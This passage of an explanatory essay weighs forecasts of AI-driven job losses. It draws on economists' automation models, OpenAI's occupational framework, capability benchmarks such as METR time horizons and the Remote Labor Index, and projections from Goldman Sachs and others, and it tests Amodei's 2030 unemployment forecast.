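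Amodei and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, who shared a stage in May, both favoured government-funded retraining. Dimon's model was the assistance the United States offered workers after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but he conceded that it had not worked, because the benefits were too hard to get.

### Economists who model full automation

A few economists have asked what happens if AI can do every task a person can, which is what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means here. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, wages can rise forever if human tasks can be endlessly complex and enough very hard ones remain. But if the human brain limits how complex those tasks can be, machines eventually pass that limit and wages collapse.

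Wages can also collapse earlier. Once machines can do enough tasks, displaced workers crowd into the rest, labour stops being scarce, and a worker earns no more than the cost of a machine that could replace her. In one of their scenarios, AI automates much office work quickly but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Pay collapses, then recovers once investment in machines catches up. They also doubt that new tasks would protect workers much. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of existing mental operations such as defining a goal, reading and judging, and a machine that can do each of those can do the job.

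*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less gloomy about pay. Restrepo is Acemoglu's co-author and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, a worker earns the value of the computing power her work saves. Computing power is never free, so wages stay above zero, and on average they are higher than before AGI. But they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, which is up to 10^28 for ten billion brains, while all computers together might one day perform 10^54.

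Neither model predicts mass unemployment in the ordinary sense, because wages in both adjust until everyone who wants work has it. Workers instead end up with low pay in one model and a tiny share of a much larger total income in the other. In practice, if pay fell below the legal minimum or below what people could live on, many would stop working, which would cause the unemployment that the model rules out. In Restrepo's model, Huang could be right about the number of jobs even if nearly all the income went to the owners of computers.

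The usual reply is that people will still want to deal with other people. Altman made this point about answering his own messages, and economists have a more general version. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards the "relational sector", which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services that are worth more because a human was involved. As machines make everything else cheap, people would spend more of their money on these, just as they shifted their spending from food to manufactured goods and services when farming became efficient. Korinek and Suh also allow for wages to keep rising even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

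Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks who would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best diagnosis because it came from a machine. In his model, some human work remains, but its pay has a ceiling. If a human therapist charged much more than the AI equivalent costs to run, patients would switch.

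The medical example is persuasive because the patient wants to get well and the doctor is a means to that. The argument is much weaker for a funeral, a friendship or a reply from Sam Altman, where the person is what the recipient wants. So the disagreement is about how much people would spend on the second kind of thing. Another difficulty for Imas is that if labour's share of income becomes very small, most customers for human services will be people who own machines, and everyone else's employment will depend on how much those owners spend on such services.

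### OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework

In April 2026, OpenAI tried to apply these ideas to actual occupations with a framework that sorts American jobs into four groups. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) gives the full method, which OpenAI summarises as three questions: whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to the work, and whether lower costs would raise demand enough to absorb the productivity gain.

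Occupations in which AI can do little go into the group with less immediate change. Where AI can do a lot, the job may grow if demand would grow enough. If demand would not grow enough, the job will reorganise if a person is still essential, and is at higher risk of automation otherwise. The table's last column shows the change in the unemployment rate between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026.

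| Category | Share of US jobs | Jobs (millions) | OpenAI's examples | Task time AI could affect | Task time reflected in ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 27 | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 90% | 24% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 35 | Lawyers, accountants, financial analysts | 67% | 15% | +0.3 points |
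| May grow with AI | 12% | 18 | Tutors, personal financial advisers | 72% | 23% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 27% | 6% | +0.6 points |

Richmond expects that employment may decline in the 24 per cent of jobs that will "reorganise", so they deserve more attention than that mild word suggests. With the high-risk group included, AI could reduce employment in 42 per cent of American jobs and increase it in 12 per cent. The company insists that the shares are not forecasts of job losses, and a decline could be small. Still, Altman's audience in Sydney would hardly have expected this balance from his firm's research a month earlier.

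The demand estimates are the weakest part. Empirical estimates exist for few occupations, so Richmond used OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 to guess how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 per cent. He calls the results rough and says they largely agree with the economics literature. For teachers, though, the model's elasticities were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.72 in the study he cites. An elasticity for a 10 per cent price cut is also a poor guide to the effect of a 90 per cent cut, since demand in the industries Bessen studied became much less elastic as prices fell. Richmond acknowledges that AI could make some work so abundant that demand no longer keeps up.

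Small changes in such guesses can move an occupation from one group to another. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) lists software developers, the occupation Huang worries about most, among the jobs that could grow, whereas OpenAI's own summary uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganise.

The framework also largely leaves out Altman's argument. It counts a human as essential if the job needs physical presence, a licence or accountability, or close personal care or teaching. Richmond notes that many customers would rather talk to a person, but the measure doesn't include that preference when it is applied to customer-service agents. Axios lists customer service among the jobs at highest risk. If Altman is right about how much people care about dealing with a person, his company's framework overstates the risk to call-centre jobs.

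### Radiologists, call centres, programmers and translators

Radiology is the optimists' favourite example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. He later said he had spoken too broadly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of practising US radiologists grew by about 12 per cent from 2010 to 2022, and that a separate study projects growth of 25.7 to 40.3 per cent by 2055.

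Hinton was clearly wrong, but the figures are weak evidence for the Jevons effect. Growth of 12 per cent in 12 years is under 1 per cent a year, and it ended in the year ChatGPT came out. The projection depends on how many training places hospitals offer, so the supply of new radiologists limits the profession as much as the demand for scans does. If there was already a shortage, AI could be reducing the need for radiologists without reducing their number.

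Huang says hospitals have a huge backlog of patients, so faster scans let them admit more people and hire more staff, but a backlog eventually runs out. Suppose ten radiologists read 1,000 scans a week, exactly as many as arrive, while 10,000 older scans are waiting. If AI lets them read 1,500 a week, they clear the backlog in 20 weeks. After that, seven radiologists can handle the new scans, and the other three are needed only if shorter waits lead doctors to keep ordering more.

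Call centres are a harder test, because Altman has said that AI can already do all of an agent's work. Slok argues that they too bear out Jevons. Rogelberg reports him as saying that employment there has held steady or grown, and that a lower cost per interaction "does not mean fewer interactions". He may be right about interactions, but a chatbot can handle the extra ones. Unlike people buying cloth, customers usually pay nothing to call, and they call because something has gone wrong, so cutting the cost of a call may not produce many more calls. The payroll data, in which only young agents have lost ground, fit neither a collapse nor Slok's expansion very well.

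The optimists' forecasts for programmers require extremely elastic demand. In July 2025 Altman said programmers had become ten times as productive, but that the world might want a hundred or a thousand times as much software. With A = 10, a hundredfold increase implies an elasticity of 2 and ten times as many programmers. A thousandfold increase implies an elasticity of 3 and a hundred times as many. OpenAI's own chart of estimated elasticities stops at 1.8, and software developers are among the most elastic occupations on it. Huang's "backlog of ideas" and his trillion lines of code have the same problem. A thousand times as much code creates jobs only if each programmer becomes less than a thousand times as productive, and AI agents that work unsupervised could raise productivity quickly.

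So far, job postings for developers have risen while young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen. Both trends fit the theory if companies want more software but would rather have experienced engineers direct AI than train beginners.

Translation comes closest to the case in which AI does the remaining 10 per cent. Very cheap translation surely makes people translate more, including emails and product reviews that nobody would have paid a professional to handle. But if a program does the whole job, the extra demand creates no work for translators. People would be left with work where mistakes have serious consequences or style matters, such as contracts, court hearings and novels, and the number of translators would depend on demand for that work alone. Publishers might commission more translated novels if AI made first drafts cheap, but lower interpreting costs won't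 lead courts to hold more hearings.

### David Solomon's argument from history

David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, relies more on history than on theory. "I'm not in the job apocalypse camp," he said on his bank's podcast in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In a later *New York Times* article, he argued that the United States had created new jobs after every disruption from electricity to the internet, and said he saw no reason for this to stop.

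Research from his own bank supports the basic claim. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs calculate that only 40 per cent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago, Edwards reports. More than 6 million Americans have computer-related jobs that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago. People in 1940 could not have named most of these occupations, so our inability to name the jobs of 2060 is no reason for despair.

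Solomon's figure of 145 per cent employment growth since 1962 is less useful because the population has grown by more than 80 per cent over the same period and many more women have taken paid work. A growing country needs more workers of most kinds whether or not technology creates jobs.

The pace of past change matters more. If 60 per cent of workers moved into new occupations over 85 years at a steady rate, about 5 per cent did so in any five years and 10 per cent in any ten. An economy with that record could probably cope if AI displaced a tenth of workers over a decade, but the record gives little reason to think it could cope if AI displaced them in two years.

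Solomon's long view averages the most recent decades, which are the least encouraging, with better ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades before 2019, automation displaced labour faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks offset less of the displacement. Employment grew more slowly as a result, and weaker productivity growth slowed it further.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour could lose its importance as horses had. Engines did not create new tasks for horses, because horses had little to offer apart from muscle. Earlier machines always left people with something they did better, usually thinking and talking, and people moved into that work. History supports Solomon as long as this remains true, but no past machine could also learn the new jobs. If AI can, workers may fare more like horses than like weavers.

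In June Solomon made a more careful case at the Economic Club of New York, transcribed in *The AI Productivity Boom with David Solomon* (2026). He said the country had created and destroyed 30 million jobs a year over the past 25 years, and that much of the economy consisted of "people serving people". The job figure shows that workers change jobs all the time. But a waiter whose restaurant closes can move to a new one without retraining, which is much easier than leaving an occupation that is shrinking everywhere.

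Solomon accepted that AI was moving unusually fast and would "dislocate" workers, as the opening of global trade in manufacturing had done 25 to 30 years earlier. He said government and business would have a responsibility to reduce the harm if it became severe. Unlike Huang, he called himself "very unsure" how things would play out. He predicted reasonably full employment "10 years out", around 2036. By then, an office worker who was 58 when he spoke could have lost her job, failed to find another and reached retirement age.

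## Forecasts of job losses in the coming years

When Huang and Altman spoke, ChatGPT had been available for three and a half years and mass unemployment had not followed. Briggs and Dong of Goldman Sachs make a similar point about technology in general, writing that predictions that it will reduce the need for human labour "have a long history but a poor track record". The usual reply is that AI in those three and a half years could do parts of jobs but not whole ones, so the period is weak evidence of how AI that can do whole jobs would affect employment.

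*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to tasks making up about 14 per cent of American work, and that people used it about one time in ten when they did those tasks. AI was therefore used in about 1.4 per cent of all work. A share that small would have little effect on employment, whether the technology was about to stall or take off.

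The economists therefore think the small effects so far are consistent with either modest change or the first stage of extreme change. In their projections, almost all the difference between the two appears after 2027, partly because every path starts from the same figures for mid-2026. But if the 1.4 per cent figure is even roughly right, what has happened since 2022 is weak evidence about 2030.

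### How much work AI agents could finish by late 2026

The evaluation group METR measures AI agents by their 50 per cent time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the software tasks they complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 14 and a half hours. In May METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

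The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, estimates that it has recently grown tenfold a year, doubling in under four months, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The estimates for long tasks are rough because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

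An agent with a 14-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for two days. At 80 per cent reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour. METR's tasks are also self-contained, mostly involve software, and have results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest success rate rose from 2.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent within eight months of the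 index's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and reported that it scored 41.3 per cent, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

That rise may have carried AI past the point where it saves a client money. The average project cost about $583. For Fable 5, the model that scored 15.8 per cent, the testers allowed up to $150 of computing per project. A client who tries the AI first, and hires a professional only if it fails, breaks even when

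success rate × $583 = $150,

or at about 26 per cent. At 15.8 per cent, a client who spent the full $150 each time would lose money. At 41.3 per cent the same client would save about $91 a project, or 16 per cent, before paying anyone to check the work. Fable 5.2 may have needed a different budget, so this is only a rough guide. Its price per unit of text is lower, at least: $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the version before, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

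A success rate of 41.3 per cent on freelance projects is not a forecast that AI will take 41.3 per cent of jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. The two best models scored 65 per cent on average in October, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. A month later, Fable 5.2 and five other models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

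Experience with older models is a poor guide to future job losses, because AI could finish far more work on its own in November 2026 than a year earlier. But it still could not do most whole jobs, and nobody has yet observed how employers behave when it can.

### Goldman Sachs' 15 million displaced workers

The best-known formal forecast is that AI will displace about 15 million American workers, or 9 per cent, over ten years. Joseph Briggs explained the method in *How will AI impact the labor market*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026. He assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15 per cent once companies have fully adopted it, then applies the historical relationship between productivity gains and displacement. This works out to 0.6 per cent of workers displaced for each 1 per cent of extra productivity.

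This figure is for gross displacement, so it includes people who quickly find another job. Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year and does not expect permanent job losses. The US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and loses about 29 million, so job creation would have to rise by only 5 per cent, or 1.5 million jobs a year, to absorb 15 million displaced workers over a decade.

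The forecast depends heavily on the job losses being spread over ten years. If AI displaces 1.5 million people a year for ten years and each takes six months to find work, about 750,000 are unemployed at any time, or 0.4 per cent of a labour force of 170 million. If it displaces the same 15 million people in two years, 3.75 million are unemployed at any time, or 2.2 per cent, and finding work would probably take longer because more people would be looking at once.

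Even the slow version averages 125,000 displaced workers a month, whereas Briggs estimated that AI was currently holding back job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month. Goldman's previous estimate was lower, at 6 to 7 per cent of the workforce, according to eWeek's *Goldman Sachs*. Part of the increase may come from a change of method. The Miami Herald reports that the bank now tracks everyone automation pushes out of a job, as well as people who are already unemployed.

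Daron Acemoglu, whose work on automation is more pessimistic than most, gave a smaller number on the same podcast. He expected net job losses within five years of "less than two to four percent". Net losses are worse than gross losses of the same size because they are what remains after new jobs have replaced some of the old ones. A net loss of 4 per cent would raise unemployment from about 4 to 8 per cent if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work. Acemoglu thought the losses would be limited because employers still lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models. He expected larger losses over 10 to 15 years if developers kept investing in replacing workers rather than helping them.

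### Surveys, scenarios and international projections

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all software engineers and acts like a highly competent chief executive. They expected the economy as a whole to stay close to existing trends.

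In the rapid case, the median economist expected labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, to fall from 62.6 per cent to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. AI would account for about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs. The economists were very unsure, and their 80 per cent range for participation in 2050 was 45.5 to 61 per cent. They expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in both 2030 and 2050, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports.

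An unemployment rate of 6 per cent understates the fall in employment because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. With 62.6 per cent of adults in the labour force and 4 per cent of them unemployed, 60.1 per cent of adults have jobs. If participation fell to 59.1 per cent and unemployment rose to 6 per cent, 55.6 per cent of adults would have jobs. The difference is about 12.5 million people by 2030, although ageing would account for some of them.

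The survey may already be out of date on the pace of AI. The economists' most likely scenario for 2030 included AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days, or about 40 hours. If METR's 50 per cent horizon doubles every seven months from its February 2026 level of 14 and a half hours, it will reach 40 hours around December 2026. AI has not met the whole scenario, which also requires household robots and high-quality novels, but the software part has moved faster than the economists expected.

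For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues make assumptions about how much work AI can do, how often people use it, how much of that work it does alone and how easily workers who lose their jobs can change occupation. They then calculate the results for the start of 2030. They do not attach probabilities to the scenarios. "Cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 per cent of American workers.

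| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

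Unemployment in the model depends heavily on how quickly employers cut pay. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, overall unemployment is only 3.1 per cent, but cognitive workers earn 42 per cent less than they would have without AI. If wages hardly adjust, unemployment reaches 15.2 per cent. A forecast of mass unemployment could therefore prove wrong even if cognitive workers fared very badly. The model also leaves out robots and recessions, either of which could make the losses larger.

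The economists also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 4.6 per cent unemployment, the same as in the substantial scenario. People who tell pollsters that AI will reduce the number of jobs may therefore expect a fairly moderate loss.

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers and projected that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million would appear, a net gain of 78 million. *Intelligence on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the new jobs are different from the old ones, so a cashier cannot simply move into one. The Forum's totals also include jobs lost and created for reasons other than AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published estimates for output instead of jobs, which Korinek and colleagues place near their own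 modest scenario.

The minority staff of a US Senate committee warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, according to GlobeSt's *AI automation threatens decades of workforce stability* (2025). That is more than six times Goldman's figure and well over half of all American jobs.

| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Central figure | Range | What it counts |
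|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs, in Goldman Sachs | Productivity gain times historical displacement | Ten years | 15 million US workers (9%) | None given | Gross displacement |
| Acemoglu, in Goldman Sachs | Expert judgement | Five years | None given | Under 2–4% of jobs | Net job losses |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Economists' median if AI progress is rapid | 2030 and 2050 | Participation of 59.1%, then 55% | 45.5–61% in 2050 | People leaving the labour force for any reason |
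| Korinek and colleagues | Model with three scenarios | Start of 2030 | None given | 3.9–11.9% | Unemployment rate |
| World Economic Forum, in *Intelligence on Artificial Intelligence* | Employer survey | 2030 | 92 million jobs lost, 170 million created | None given | Gross losses and net change, worldwide |
| Senate committee staff, in GlobeSt | Staff analysis | Ten years | None given | Up to nearly 100 million US jobs | Gross losses |

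Goldman's figure of 15 million is the number of people who must change jobs, while the Forum's 78 million is a net gain in jobs, so both can be right. Briggs and Acemoglu, however, disagree about whether new jobs will fully replace the lost ones.

### A test of Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Amodei forecast the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of up to 20 per cent by May 2030. A 20 per cent rate would be about twice the highest annual rate after the 2008 financial crisis.

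In June 2026 unemployment was 4.2 per cent, or about 7 million people. A rate of 20 per cent in a labour force of the same size would be 34 million people. To reach that by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 570,000 a month for almost four years. That is roughly 40 to 60 times Briggs's estimate of AI's current monthly drag on jobs.

Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs, a 50 per cent fall by May 2030, is closer to the current trend. In the ADP payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, or 3 per cent a year. At that pace the total fall would be about 22 per cent by May 2030. To reach 50 per cent, employment would have to fall by about 14 per cent a year from June 2026, more than four times as fast. This comparison favours Amodei, because it counts losses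 from before he made the forecast and assumes that AI caused the whole fall, which is doubtful.

Losing half of entry-level cognitive jobs would probably not raise unemployment to the 20 per cent in the forecast. If one in five cognitive jobs is entry-level, half of those jobs would be about 6 per cent of all employment. Unemployment would rise to about 10 per cent if nobody who lost one found other work. For it to reach 20 per cent, AI would also have to displace millions of experienced workers, or a recession would have to add to the losses. Even in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's own institute, unemployment reaches only 11.9 per cent.

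High unemployment in 2030 would not by itself prove Amodei right, because shocks unrelated to AI could also cause it. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* attributes the slowdown in job growth in late 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration. Unemployment could also stay low despite job losses if many displaced workers gave up looking for work, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The share of adults with jobs is therefore a useful second check.

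If the trend up to mid-2026 continued, both parts of the forecast would be wrong by a wide margin. Amodei's best defence is that he expects job losses to accelerate sharply as AI improves. That is possible, but the later the acceleration starts, the faster it would have to be. If unemployment were still 4.2 per cent at the end of 2027, it would have to rise by more than half a percentage point every month to reach 20 per cent in time.

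### The pace of AI and the pace of adoption

People who expect such a bend usually expect AI to improve very fast. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in large part because AI had advanced so rapidly in mathematics.

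The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave 2040 as his median date, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before 2040 as after. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029.

Erdil's timeline is slower, but it would still be far more disruptive than Goldman's forecast. If AI went from doing almost none of the economy's work to all of it by 2040, it would take over about 7 per cent of that work a year. Briggs expects AI to displace 9 per cent of workers over a decade. Someone who accepts Erdil's date could reject Amodei's forecast for 2030 and still expect enormous job losses in the following ten years.

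In Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. The first two groups disagree about how fast change will come, but people in the third may expect either fast or slow change. Huang, for example, expects AI to advance quickly and still predicts more jobs.

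The economists' survey supports this distinction. According to a statistical breakdown of the answers in the working paper of the same name (2026), the experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Two economists who both expect Patel's AI by 2030 may still disagree sharply about employment.

Adoption is one reason. In Korinek and colleagues' framework, the share of work AI affects is the share it can do multiplied by the share of cases in which people use it. If Patel is right, AI will be able to do all cognitive work, 62 per cent of the total, by 2030. If people then use it in only 20 per cent of cases, it would affect about 12 per cent of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. At 60 per cent use, it would affect 37 per cent, more than in the extreme scenario.

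Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects AI adoption to take much longer than the growth of AI's abilities. A company has to give the AI the right information, which may include private records, and the system has to be worth its cost. He told Goldman's podcast that AI's effect on workers looked more like a rising tide than a crashing wave, so people who pay attention can see it coming. But an AI as good as the best experts could do much of its own installation, including training staff and writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Past technologies could not do this, so their slow spread may be a poor guide to AI's if Patel's timeline is right.

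### Large losses after a failed early forecast

A forecaster can accept Altman's correction about the past and still think large job losses are as likely as not. Suppose that in 2022 she thought three outcomes were equally likely: large losses by 2026, large losses only after 2026, and no large losses. By May 2026 she can rule out the first. If she has learnt nothing else, the other two are still equally likely, so her estimate of the chance of large losses falls from two-thirds to one-half.

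She has since learnt that the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only a few per cent a year before Fable 5.2 came out. So for most of the period in which Altman's forecast failed, AI could not yet finish much freelance work unaided. This should make her more worried about the years after 2026.

Altman says he misjudged society, not the technology, and his mistake should also make forecasters more cautious about the new scores. A forecaster who predicts mass layoffs in 2027 from a score of 41.3 per cent alone is repeating that mistake. A better forecast would allow for a longer delay between AI gaining an ability and employers using it, and would give a wide range of dates.

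OpenAI's own economists take a similar view. In the company's framework for American jobs, Richmond warns against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". Altman corrected the first error in Sydney, but the small job losses up to May 2026 do not rule out a large impact in the long run.
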